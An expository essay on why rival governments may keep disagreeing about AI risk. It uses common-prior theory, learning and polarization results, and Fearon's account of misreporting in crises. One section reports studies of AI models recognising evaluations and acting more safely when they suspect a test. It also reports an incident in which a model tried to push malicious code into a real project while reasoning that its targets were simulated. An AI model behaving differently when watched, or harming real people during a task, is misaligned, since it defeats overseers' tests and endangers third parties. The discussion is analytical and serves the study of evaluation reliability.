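A common prior might describe the beliefs everyone shared at some earlier time, before each person learned different things. Savage's theory gives no reason to expect that such a time ever existed, and Hellman reports the objection that it never did, because from birth people receive different sensory data and interpret it in their own ways. Alternatively, the priors in a model might only be a notational device for describing what people believe now about the world and each other. Gul argued that the claim that people share a prior is then impossible to interpret.

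Aumann replied in the same year that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He proved that people must have a common prior if they update by Bayes' rule and any two of them with the same information would assign the same probabilities. They need never have had the same information, because arguments from axioms often rely on situations that never occurred.

This reply does explain what a common prior means. Two governments have one if they would give the same estimate when they had the same information, and it makes sense to claim this even if they never have the same information. But the reply gives no reason to believe the claim, and Hédoin calls it tautological because its main condition already amounts to a common prior. He suggests that, on the most charitable reading, Aumann was describing a method in which economists choose to look for explanations in what people know.

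Bonanno and Nehring (1996) avoided Gul's objection in another way, by defining common priors entirely in terms of people's present beliefs. We can then ask whether a set of beliefs is consistent with a common prior without imagining an earlier stage.

### Betting as a test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* points out that any one person's current beliefs could have come from some prior. It is harder to say when a single prior could account for everyone's beliefs, and the answer involves bets.

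Suppose Government A thinks an AI system is 30% likely to be dangerous and Government B thinks it is 1% likely. Neither has any private information, and all of this is common knowledge. They could make a bet in which B pays A $90 if the system proves dangerous and A pays B $10 if it proves safe. Each would expect to profit and know that the other does too, even though one side's gain is the other's loss. A expects to gain 0.3 × $90 − 0.7 × $10 = $20, and B expects to gain 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $90 = $9.

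This cannot happen to two people with a common prior. The proof resembles that of Aumann's theorem. Let M again be the set of states that the ant can reach. If it is common knowledge that both people expect to gain, then each person's expected gain is positive in every one of their own cells in M, and so it is positive on average over M. But one person's gain is the other's loss, so with a single prior the two averages must add up to zero and can't both be positive.

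Several economists, including Morris, proved the converse in the 1990s. A common prior exists if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to win. The proofs rest on a fact that Samet (1996) points out in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*. Every prior that could have produced a person's current beliefs is a weighted average of that person's posteriors in their various cells, so these priors form a solid shape without dents. If two people's shapes do not touch, a flat surface fits between them, and its position gives the payments for a bet that both expect to win. The equivalence holds for finitely many states, but *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States* describes infinite cases in which it fails.

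The two governments in the earlier example shared a prior of 10%, and their private tests moved their estimates to 31% and 2.7%. They would also have wanted the $90 bet at first. But each side's willingness to bet would have revealed its test result, and both would have returned their estimates to 10%, at which neither expects to gain from the bet.

Samet found another test for a common prior, which uses chains of expectations instead of bets. A chain starts with one side's estimate, followed by what that side expects the other's estimate to be, then what it expects the other to expect, and so on. In the 10% example, A's estimate after an alarm is 31%. A expects B's estimate to be 13.5% on average, and expects B's average expectation of A's estimate to be 10.6%. Further steps approach 10%, the common prior. If the governments have openly known priors of 30% and 1%, a chain that begins with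 A's estimate stays at 30% and one that begins with B's stays at 1%. Samet proved that a common prior exists exactly when all such chains lead to the same number, whatever quantity people are estimating.

People bet against each other on sport and in financial markets, but this is weak evidence that their priors differ. Hellman lists other possible causes, including errors, limited reasoning and a lack of common knowledge, and some people enjoy gambling. Betting is useless in practice as a test for different priors about human extinction, because a government that bet on extinction and won could not collect.

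### Why questions about beliefs cannot settle the matter

The betting test refers to common knowledge, which has infinitely many levels. An investigator can ask about only a few of them. Lipman (2003) shows in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that no finite number is enough.

Suppose two people have different priors and neither has private information. One thinks the probability that an AI system is dangerous is 2/3, and the other thinks it is 1/3. Lipman, who uses the value of an asset as his example, shows how to construct a second situation that looks the same but has a common prior. Here, it has eight equally likely states. The system is dangerous in D1 to D4 and safe in S1 to S4, and the true state is D1.

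| First person's cells | First person's estimate | Second person's cells | Second person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| {D1, D2, S1} | 2/3 | {D1, S1, S2} | 1/3 |
| {D3, D4, S2} | 2/3 | {D2, S3, S4} | 1/3 |
| {S3, S4} | 0 | {D3, D4} | 1 |

At D1 the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, as before. Each person also knows the other's estimate, because it is the same in all three states that they consider possible. The difference appears one level higher, where the first person does not know that the second knows the first's estimate is 2/3. This is because the first person can't rule out D2, and at D2 the second person couldn't rule out S3, where the first person's estimate would be 0. Doubling the number of states hides the difference for one more level, and with 2,048 states it stays hidden for ten.

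Lipman proved that something similar is possible for any beliefs in a finite model, with one kind of exception. If someone is certain that the risk is low and also certain that the other person rules out a low risk, no common prior could have produced those beliefs. More generally, the result requires that, before either person has any information, neither rules out something the other considers possible.

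An investigator who interviews officials about their own estimates, their rivals' estimates and what their rivals think of theirs therefore can't prove that the two sides have different priors, because the difference could always be in their private information. Conversation eventually separates the two cases. In the eight-state example, if the two people state their estimates in turn, they say 2/3, 1/3 and then 1/2, and agree. People whose priors really differ would repeat 2/3 and 1/3 for ever. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that people with a common prior can also stay deadlocked for any number of turns, so a deadlock doesn't prove that priors differ, however long it has lasted.

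The result limits what can be proved, but people can still judge what is likely. Explaining a long dispute with a common prior requires very particular private information that affects only what people believe about each other's beliefs, many levels up. That explanation is far-fetched if two analysts have read the same files and argued for a month. An investigator would do better to find out what each side has seen and how each responds to new evidence that both see.

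Abstract mathematics does not help us estimate how often people share a prior. Lipman's theorem implies that any set of beliefs satisfying his condition is close to one with a common prior, in the sense that the two agree at many levels of belief. Hellman keeps the list of states fixed and finds that common priors are extremely rare, except for certain special pairs of partitions. The results are compatible because they measure closeness differently, and neither uses data about real people.

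### What shared evidence does to unequal priors

People with different priors may still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. Suppose Government A starts at 30% and Government B at 1%, and both now watch the same tests. As before, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 4.

A's prior odds are 3 to 7 and B's are 1 to 99, so A's odds are about 42 times B's. When an alarm sounds, each government multiplies its odds by 4. A's odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 63%, and B's become 4 to 99, or 3.9%. A's odds remain about 42 times B's, however many alarms the governments hear.

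| Shared alarms | Government A | Government B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% | 29 |
| 1 | 63% | 3.9% | 59 |
| 2 | 87% | 14% | 73 |
| 3 | 96% | 39% | 57 |
| 4 | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 91% | 9 |

The gap between the two governments' estimates grows before it shrinks. After two alarms, both are more worried but further apart than when they started. Both are updating correctly, and three more alarms will bring them within nine points of each other, but an observer who saw only the first two might conclude that the evidence was driving them apart or that one government was ignoring it.

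In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about convergence of this kind. It concerns two people who watch the same endless stream of evidence and whose priors agree on which events have zero probability. Each can be certain that, as the evidence accumulates, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future course of that evidence will shrink towards zero. Economists often summarise such results as "the data swamps the prior", a phrase quoted in *Learning under Diverse World Views*.

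The condition about zero probabilities is essential, because a government whose prior for danger is exactly 0% has prior odds of zero, which stay at zero however many times they are multiplied by 4. But someone who starts at 0.01% would pass 50% after seven alarms.

The theorem's guarantee is also weaker than it may seem, because it covers only the gap in percentage points, as do the bounds on honest exchange. If the governments run four tests and none raises an alarm, their estimates fall to 0.17% and 0.004%, but A still thinks danger about 42 times as likely as B does.

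The theorem also does not specify how long convergence takes, and it covers only what the evidence can reveal. Anyone can repeat the alarm tests, and if the system is dangerous, about eight tests should on average produce five more alarms than silences, which is enough to bring the two governments within nine points of each other. No such series of trials is possible for a catastrophe that would happen at most once, so people have to rely on indirect evidence that may be slow to arrive.

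Many economists use learning to justify assuming common priors. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* traces a strong form of this argument to Savage. In this form, people's long experience should already have brought their beliefs together, so a model may as well begin after that has happened. This is reasonable for the chance of rain in April but much less so for a new technology. In *Speculative Investor Behavior and Learning*, Morris (1995) shows that different priors can have large effects while people are still learning. Traders who will eventually agree about a company's dividends pay a premium for its shares in the meantime, because each hopes to resell them before everyone has learned the truth. He uses this to explain a puzzle about the prices of newly listed companies, where there is little past experience to learn from. Governments deciding what to do about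 AI are in a similar position, and they may have to act well before there is enough evidence to settle the disagreements.

All these calculations assume that both governments agree on how much an alarm should count. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) question the learning argument by dropping that assumption.

### A dispute about the causes of war

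Political scientists have argued over whether different priors are a legitimate explanation of conflict. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam published a model in 2004 in which two nations bargain while they fight, starting with different priors about which of them would win if the war continued to a decisive end. In *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, Smith and Stam (2006) describe this divergence as one of the basic causes of war in the model, and say they aimed to explain how rational opponents who disagree in this way might settle their disagreement by fighting. Both sides see the result of a battle and update their beliefs.

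Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that explaining war by different priors comes close to assuming the conclusion. They argue that it is like saying that nations fight because they like to. Assuming a common prior would require the theorist to explain how the two sides came to disagree and later to agree.

Fey and Ramsay also deny that Smith and Stam needed different priors. Smith and Stam had argued that two countries with a common prior must draw the same conclusion from the same event, which does not happen in reality. Fey and Ramsay give counterexamples in which two countries watch a new weapon in someone else's war. In one, there are six equally likely states, and country A would win a war against country B only in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A's information leaves states 2, 5 and 6, and B's leaves 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at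 1/3. Both then learn that state 3 is false. A already knew this and stays at 1/3, but B now has only states 2 and 5 left and moves to 1/2, so the two countries disagree after the same news even though they are rational and share a prior.

Smith and Stam replied that their approach was a useful way of studying the puzzle they had set themselves.

Fey and Ramsay's counterexample refutes the claim that rational countries must have different priors if they respond differently to the same event. They may instead have different private information. Lipman's theorem, published two years earlier, suggests that the point is very general, since a common prior can reproduce almost any pattern of beliefs up to any finite level.

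But Fey and Ramsay also concede that assuming common priors has a drawback. Rational actors with a common prior will not enter a wasteful war when it is common knowledge that one of them must lose and that some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. Fey and Ramsay had already treated this point formally in a 2004 draft on mutual optimism, where both sides expect to do well from fighting. They wonder whether Smith and Stam's nations would fight at all if they had a common prior. A scholar who believes that honest overconfidence on both sides has caused real wars could take this as a reason to give up the assumption.

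Finally, Fey and Ramsay question what different priors could represent. They count education, culture and life experience as information, which seems to leave nothing for a prior to come from. This challenge depends partly on how they define information. If everything that shaped an official's outlook counts as information, the official's prior is what they would have thought before any of it happened, and it is hard to say what that would be. Gul's objection applies here too. In practice, it may be more useful to treat the outlook officials bring to a crisis as their prior, wherever it came from.

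On that reading, the charge of circularity is fair against anyone who infers different priors only from the fact that a war broke out. The charge would be much weaker if someone measured the priors separately, for example from plans and assessments each side wrote before the crisis, and showed that they predicted which disputes led to war and how quickly the fighting brought the two sides' expectations together. Smith and Stam's model shows how different priors could lead to war, but a model alone can't show that any particular war began this way.

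## The view that the same evidence can be read in different ways

Shared evidence reliably brings people's estimates together only if they agree on what it indicates. Suppose Governments A and B both start with a 10% prior that an AI system is dangerous, and both see the same five tests, all of which raise an alarm. Government A gives each alarm a likelihood ratio of 4, as before. Government B thinks this test raises an alarm 80% of the time whether a system is dangerous or safe, so it gives each alarm a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it treats the alarm as no evidence.

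Five alarms each multiply A's odds by 4, for a total factor of 1,024. A's odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of 99%. Each alarm multiplies B's odds by 1, so B's probability stays at 10%.

More alarms will not settle the two governments' disagreement about the danger, because they now expect almost the same thing from the next test. A gives another alarm a 79.5% chance and B gives it 80%. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees only agreement about future test results.

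The two governments can still disagree even if B is not certain that the test is useless. Suppose each gives some probability to B's theory of the test and the rest to A's. After a very long series in which 80% of tests raise an alarm, both can rule out a safe system with a working test, but not a safe system with a faulty test. A government that initially gave the fault a 1% chance ends up giving danger a 92% probability. A government that initially gave the fault a 50% chance ends up giving danger an 18% probability, and further alarms will not change that figure.

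### How a small doubt can prevent agreement

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, the published version of their 2006 paper, prove that much smaller doubts can be enough. Liang sets out their example with an unknown parameter, either A or B, and a series of signals, each either a or b. For the two governments, the parameter is whether the system is dangerous or safe, and each signal is an alarm or a silence. The test raises an alarm with probability γ if the system is dangerous, and stays silent with probability γ if it is safe. Neither government knows the test's accuracy, γ.

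Suppose each government puts 99% of its probability on a narrow band of values for γ, the test's accuracy, and spreads the other 1% evenly over all values from 0% to 100%. A's band runs from 79% to 81%, and B's runs from 69% to 71%. The evenly spread 1% includes accuracies below 50%, at which the test would raise more alarms for safe systems than for dangerous ones.

Suppose that, over an endless series of tests, 80% raise an alarm. Either the system is dangerous and the test is 80% accurate, or the system is safe and the test is 20% accurate. A's band contains 80% but not 20%, so A considers this result about 5,000 times more probable if the system is dangerous, and its estimate rises from 10% to 99.8%. Both accuracies fall outside B's band, and B considered them equally improbable. B therefore learns that it was wrong about the test but nothing about the system, and its estimate stays at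 10%. If 70% of the tests had raised an alarm, government B's estimate would have risen to 99.8% and government A's would have stayed at 10%.

Before the tests begin, each government is about 99% sure that it will come very close to the truth and that the other will return to its prior. Shrinking the bands and the remainder makes both surer of this. But if the doubt is exactly zero, they agree. A government that is completely certain of 70% accuracy has to attribute the extra alarms to chance. It concludes that the system is dangerous, because an alarm rate of 80% is much closer to 70% than to 30%.

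Liang points out that such certainty is strange. If someone is certain that a test is 80% accurate and every result is an alarm, they become more and more convinced of the danger but still expect one test in five to raise no alarm.

Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that, if the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs will stay very close for a long time before they separate. With the bands above and alarms in exactly 80% of tests, the estimates develop as follows.

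| Tests so far | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% |
| 200 | 99% | 53% |
| 500 | 99.6% | 10% |

After 50 tests, B can still believe that a 70% accurate test raised 40 alarms by chance. After 500 tests and 400 alarms, chance is no longer plausible, and B is left with two explanations that it had thought equally far-fetched.

Acemoglu and colleagues' theorem shows only that, for any model in which people know how accurate their evidence is, some tiny doubt about that accuracy prevents agreement, even between people who expect the same accuracy. Not every tiny doubt has this effect. In one standard case, the result depends on how fast someone's probabilities fall as accuracies get further from what they expect. Agreement can break down if they fall slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but it survives if they fall as fast as the tails of a bell curve.

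Governments are unlikely to run hundreds of independent tests for the same danger, so these tiny doubts probably matter less to them than large, ordinary ones, such as whether to give a fault a 1% or a 50% chance.

Acemoglu and colleagues also give an example from weapons inspections. Nuclear residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites looks like proof. But if inspectors find residue everywhere they look, they should suspect that their instruments are faulty or are reacting to something in the local geography. Beyond some point, finding more residue should make them less confident that there is a programme, and two governments may reasonably disagree about where that point is.

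### Tests that an AI model may recognise

The results of tests on AI models can be read in more than one way. A model that behaves well may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason.

Suppose both governments again start at 10%, and a model passes a very long series of tests. A dangerous model would have failed one by now unless it could recognise the tests, in which case it would have passed them all, just as a safe one would. If a government thinks a dangerous model has only a 1% chance of being able to recognise the tests, its estimate falls to about 0.1%. If it thinks the chance is 90%, its estimate falls only to about 9%. The second estimate is about 80 times the first, and further passes will not bring them together.

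Current models are fairly good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. These results measure what models can do when asked. While working, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or it might recognise a test without saying so.

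*SayDo* (2026) evaluates whether models act safely in conversation and when controlling simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where the researchers could see the model's reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test, unprompted, in 19% of single-turn episodes and 6% of those in which it controlled the robot step by step. Most of the episodes in which a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it did not. The other two models with downloadable weights also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test.

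A worried government could take this to mean that models behave better when they think someone is watching, so tests understate the danger. A less worried one could reply that the most obvious hazards both look like tests and make any model more careful, so the suspicion may have changed nothing. The researchers warn that simulated tests may underestimate unsafe behaviour, but they also found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model wondered whether the right response to a test was to refuse, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

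Bad behaviour can be ambiguous too. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project run by real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. That could make the attack look like a mistake about the setting. But the model's arguments for this were invalid, and it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

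According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found in separate analyses that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Both are expert organisations with similar findings, so ignorance or a lack of data does not obviously explain their disagreement.

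### When one piece of evidence moves people in opposite directions

In the examples so far, evidence changed one government's view but not the other's. Sometimes the same evidence seems to move people's views in opposite directions and further apart, which economists call polarization. *Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) describes a 1983 experiment by the psychologists Darley and Gross. One group received information suggesting that a child came from a rich background, and another that she came from a poor one. Both groups then watched the same film of her answering some test questions correctly and others incorrectly. After the film, the first group rated her reading ability higher than before, and the second rated it lower.

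Dixit and Weibull argue in *Political Polarization* (2006) that rational people can polarize. For example, when a government policy fails, some citizens want to reverse it while others want to strengthen it. Baliga and colleagues prove that people cannot polarize if they update by Bayes' rule and agree on how likely the evidence is under each possible state of affairs.

If people agree on the likelihood ratio of the evidence for a claim that is either true or false, that evidence moves everyone's odds in the same direction, up if the ratio is above 1 and down if it is below 1.

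When a quantity has several possible values, such as the damage an AI failure would do, one must define what it means for beliefs to move up. In the definition that Dixit and Weibull proposed and Baliga and colleagues adopted, beliefs move up if the probability of damage at or above each level does not fall, and rises for at least one level. An optimist's beliefs can move down only if the evidence is at least as likely under the lowest level of damage as under the highest, and a pessimist's can move up only if it is at least as likely under the highest as under the lowest. Both can happen only if the evidence is equally likely under the two extremes. Baliga and colleagues show, working up from the lowest level, that neither person's beliefs then change.

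The two papers seem to conflict because, as Baliga and colleagues point out, Dixit and Weibull's examples do not meet their own definition. People's averages or medians move apart there, which is a weaker condition. This can happen, for instance, when two people score small damage as 0, moderate damage as 50 and severe damage as 100, and both learn that moderate damage is impossible because failures either stay small or run out of control.

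| | Small | Moderate | Severe | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist before | 40% | 50% | 10% | 35 |
| Optimist after | 80% | 0% | 20% | 20 |
| Pessimist before | 10% | 50% | 40% | 65 |
| Pessimist after | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80 |

The gap between the averages has grown from 30 points to 60. But the optimist and the pessimist have both doubled their probability of severe damage, so they moved in the same direction on the question that matters most for preventing a catastrophe.

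Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2026) shows that people can polarize in the stricter sense when they consider more than one question. His example concerns economic and immigration policy, but the same numbers work for the questions of whether AI will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and whether it will be hard to control. The optimist gives "no" to both questions a probability of 3/8, "yes" to both 1/8, and each of the two mixed answers 1/4. The pessimist has the same probabilities with "yes" and "no" swapped. Both then learn that the two questions have the same answer, but not which answer it is.

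The optimist and the pessimist both rule out the mixed answers. The optimist now gives "no" to both questions a probability of 3/4 and "yes" to both a probability of 1/4, so the optimist's probability that AI will soon be that powerful falls from 37.5% to 25%. The pessimist's rises from 62.5% to 75%. The same thing happens on the question of control.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two people agree about the evidence only when they consider both questions together. As evidence about power alone, the news has a likelihood ratio of 5/9 for the optimist and 9/5 for the pessimist. The optimist expects AI to be easy to control, so the news that the answers match suggests that it will also be weak. The pessimist reasons the other way. Their readings differ only because their priors do, and neither has to distrust the source or make a mistake.

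Danenberg attributes much of the apparent conflict in this literature to differing definitions of polarization. If it means that people move apart on every question taken separately, it is possible, and it can persist through an endless stream of evidence if the evidence never distinguishes the remaining possibilities. If people must also move apart on the chance that the answers to several questions are all high, a single piece of evidence can polarize them but an endless stream cannot. Under the strictest definition, which extends Baliga and colleagues' condition to all the questions at once, even a single piece of evidence cannot polarize them.

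The choice of definition could change what a government concludes about its rival. If a catastrophe requires AI to be both powerful and hard to control, the probability of that combination doubles for both sides, from 12.5% to 25% for the optimist and from 37.5% to 75% for the pessimist. A survey about the combination would therefore show both sides becoming more worried, while separate questions about power and control would show them moving apart.

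### Disagreement about the question itself

Two governments, like the people who publish values of p(doom), may use the same word for different outcomes. Suppose both think there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, a 4% chance that people survive but permanently lose control of AI systems, and a 10% chance that the worst that happens is an AI escape that operators end within days. A government that counts only extinction as a catastrophe would report a 1% risk, while one that counts all three outcomes would report 15%.

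From outside, a difference in definitions can look just like a disagreement over evidence. If both governments learned that brief escapes were becoming more common, B's estimate would rise and A's would stay at 1%, much as the five alarms changed one government's estimate and not the other's. To tell the two situations apart, each government can give an estimate under the other's definition. The gap will disappear if only their definitions differ, but not if they read the evidence differently.

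"Loss of control" is open to the same confusion. Two governments could accept every fact in AISI's report and still disagree about whether loss of control has ever happened. One that applies the term whenever an AI system takes harmful action that nobody authorised might count the Mythos 5 incident, while one that reserves it for systems that people cannot correct or stop would not.

### Agreeing in advance

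The governments in the alarm example could have found the source of their disagreement before the first test by each writing down how likely an alarm is if the system is dangerous and how likely if it is safe. A would write 80% and 20%, and B would write 80% and 80%. They would then know that they disagree about false alarms, which is a much narrower question than whether the system is dangerous. They could investigate it by running the test on systems that both accept as harmless and counting the alarms.

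This is harder when the doubt is about whether a model recognises tests, because measuring how often a dangerous model would pass requires dangerous models that can recognise tests. A model that researchers train to behave this way may differ from one that learned to do so unnoticed. Governments can still decide beforehand how much a pass should count, and whether a failure counts if the model says it believed the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such failures as important evidence. If two governments adopt that rule before a test, neither can drop it afterwards without the other noticing.

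People with rival estimates should also agree on which results would make them distrust the test, as the inspectors would if they found residue everywhere. Such agreement will not remove a difference in priors, but it means that shared evidence can narrow the difference.

The governments can resolve a disagreement over words without new evidence. They can replace "catastrophe" with an event that an outsider could check, such as an AI system causing at least a million deaths before 2040, and say who would decide whether an AI system was the cause. If they cannot agree on one event, each can propose one and publish estimates for both.

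## The view that rivals shade the estimates they state

Agreeing in advance on what a test result would mean helps only if each government then reports its results truthfully. A government that would gain from alarming or reassuring its rival has a reason to misreport them. If this is why disagreement lasts, the rivals' real estimates may be fairly close, or could easily become so, but each side misstates its own and discounts what the other says.

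### Fearon's argument

The standard version of this argument is about war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) points out that wars are costly, so there is normally some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Suppose two states have to divide $100, and a war for the whole sum would cost each $20. If they agree that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would do better with any split that gives each more than that. But if each is certain it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

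Fearon considers three reasons why both sides might expect to win. Leaders may be carried away by emotion, for example by a belief that their own soldiers are braver. Analysts may reach different conclusions because war is so complex. Or each side may know things the other does not, such as how good its troops are or what an ally will do. Like Harsanyi, Fearon holds that fully rational people with the same information would reach the same estimate, so he counts only the third reason as rational. That view rules out the different priors that Smith and Stam later put in their model.

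Private information is only part of the explanation, because leaders who know that the enemy has secrets should realise that their own estimates are incomplete, and both sides would gain from pooling what they know. Fearon argues that leaders hold back information because they want good terms as well as wanting to avoid war. A state may exaggerate its strength or its resolve in order to win concessions. It may hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight so as not to look like the aggressor.

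In July 1914, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say it even if it were false. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was hiding how firmly Germany backed Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

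Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region and knew how much its little-tested army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

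These cases show that misstatement and disbelief can keep estimates apart, but not how often they do. Fearon chose the cases to illustrate a theory of war, so crises in which leaders believed each other and settled would not be among them.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk means statements that carry no direct penalty and cannot be checked. In Sobel's formal definition (*Cheap Talk*, 2007), what each side gains depends on the facts and on what the listener does, but not on which message the speaker sends.

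The two governments in the earlier example share a 10% prior and each run one test. Government B saw no alarm, so its estimate fell to 2.7%. Government A now says that its own test raised an alarm. How far B should revise its estimate depends on how often A would claim an alarm if it had seen none.

If A always tells the truth, its claim of an alarm has the same likelihood ratio as the alarm itself, which is 4, and B's estimate moves to 10%. If A also claims an alarm half the times it saw none, it claims one with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 when the system is dangerous and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 when it is safe. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and B's estimate moves to 4%. If A always claims an alarm, the likelihood ratio is 1 and B's estimate does not change.

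| How A reports its test | B's estimate if A claims an alarm | B's estimate if A reports no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully | 10% | 0.7% |
| Claims an alarm half the times it saw none | 4% | 0.7% |
| Always claims an alarm | 2.7% | (A never says this) |
| Hides half of its alarms | 10% | 1.8% |

When a government known to exaggerate says something reassuring, others can still believe it. In the second row, A never falsely reports "no alarm", so B gives that report its full weight. In the fourth row, A habitually hides alarms, so B fully believes A's warnings and discounts its reassurances.

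The table takes A's habits as given, but *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what a speaker will choose to say when the listener expects some distortion. Suppose that the danger of an AI system is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that only Government A knows it. Government B will slow its own AI programme by some amount on the same scale. B wants this amount to match the danger, but A wants B to slow down by 10 points more than that. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones.

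A can't convey the exact number. If B believed whatever number A stated, A would add 10. If B learned to subtract 10, A would add 20, and so on. But A can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30. If A says "below", B slows by 15, the middle of the range from 0 to 30. If A says "above", B slows by 65. When the danger is exactly 30, A would like B to slow by 40, which is 25 points from either response, so A likes the two equally. When the danger is lower, A prefers 15, and when it is higher, A prefers 65, so A has no reason to lie.

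If A wanted only 2 extra points, its statements could distinguish five levels of danger, with boundaries at 4, 16, 36 and 64. If it wanted 25 or more, its statements could convey no information. The levels get wider towards the top, so a speaker with a reason to exaggerate is least precise when the danger is greatest.

Sobel and Crawford prove that under standard assumptions cheap talk always works this way, with the speaker in effect naming a range instead of a value. Under some further assumptions, if the two sides settle on the most informative way of talking, the listener does better the more alike their preferences are. But they may not settle on it, because if B ignores everything A says, A has no reason to say anything meaningful.

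In Fearon's model of a crisis, cheap talk is even less useful. One state announces what it would fight for, and the other then decides how much territory to seize. If a tougher announcement led to a smaller seizure, every state would make the toughest announcement, whatever it intended. The second state therefore ignores the announcement, and the risk of war is the same as if it had not been made.

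Governments can make their statements more credible by making sacrifices or taking risks to back them. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that leaders would be punished at home for breaking. Such an action is evidence of sincerity only if a bluffer would be less willing to take it. In a crisis, many actions that meet this condition also make war more likely. A government that calls a type of AI system dangerous could show that it means what it says more safely, by giving up that type of system itself.

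### Evidence that can be checked

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the theory of verifiable claims to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it.

Suppose Government A can show B the original record of its test but cannot forge one. If A wants B to worry, it will show the record whenever there was an alarm. So if A shows nothing, B can conclude that there was no alarm and lower its estimate from 2.7% to 0.7%, just as it would after an honest report.

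The same reasoning works when there are many possible results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains it for companies. The company with the best news will disclose it. Investors then know that any silent company has worse news, so the company with the second-best news does better by disclosing too. The argument continues down the list until every company has disclosed.

This depends on the listener knowing that the speaker has something to disclose. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A ran the test, A's silence lowers B's estimate only to 1.8%, instead of 0.7%. Disclosure must also be easy, and the speaker must know how the listener will interpret it. The blog's title refers to a speaker who is unsure of the audience's preferences and may do best to say nothing. A government with evidence that a powerful AI system is dangerous could be in this position, because it may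 not know whether its rival would slow down or try to build the same system.

People also read less into silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the prediction in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the players guessing that information were not suspicious enough of silence, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. Governments judging a rival's silence about a possible catastrophe will rarely get such feedback.

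Lindsey (2018) argues from historical cases that leaders have found many ways to prove their strength without losing much, by revealing facts that their rivals could check. During the siege of Fort Niagara in 1759, the British let the French commander meet officers of a French relief force they had just defeated, so that he could confirm the balance of power for himself. In 1887, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria.

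These examples weaken the general claim that rivals can't share what they know, but they don't rebut Fearon's example of Japan. A defeated army and a signed treaty remain useful after the enemy has seen them, while Japan's advantage depended partly on a plan that would have been less useful once Russia knew it. Evidence about AI could be of either kind. A count of failed safety tests may reveal little that a rival could use, but a rival could learn how to break into a computer network from a full record of how a model did it.

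### What a rival's willingness to fight reveals

Even if rivals' words are unreliable, their actions might show what they believe. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay use reasoning like Aumann's to argue that such mutual optimism cannot explain a war between rational states.

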